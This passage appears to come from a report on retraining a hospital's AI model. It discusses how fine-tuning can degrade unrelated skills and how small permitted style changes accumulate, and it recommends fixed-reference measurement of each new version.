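However, a change that helps in one place can do harm in another. In the same study by Krishna and colleagues, training on maths cut accuracy at classifying the sentiment of product reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%. The hospital has also tested its existing assistant with patients, and staff know how to read its answers. An unrequested change, even a pleasant one, is untested with patients and unfamiliar to staff. Anyone who calls it an improvement may also be relying on the same judge that rewarded it.

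It seems best for the hospital to hold only the protected features within their limits, let the free ones change, and report any large changes in them. If readers then prefer the plainer explanations, the hospital can make plainness a required feature of the next version and test for it.

Small permitted changes can add up. If the hospital retrains its assistant five times and necessity modals fall by 0.2 SD each time, every update stays within the 0.25 SD tolerance, but the total drop is 1 SD. The hospital should therefore measure each new version against one fixed reference, and replace that reference only after deciding that it prefers the new style.
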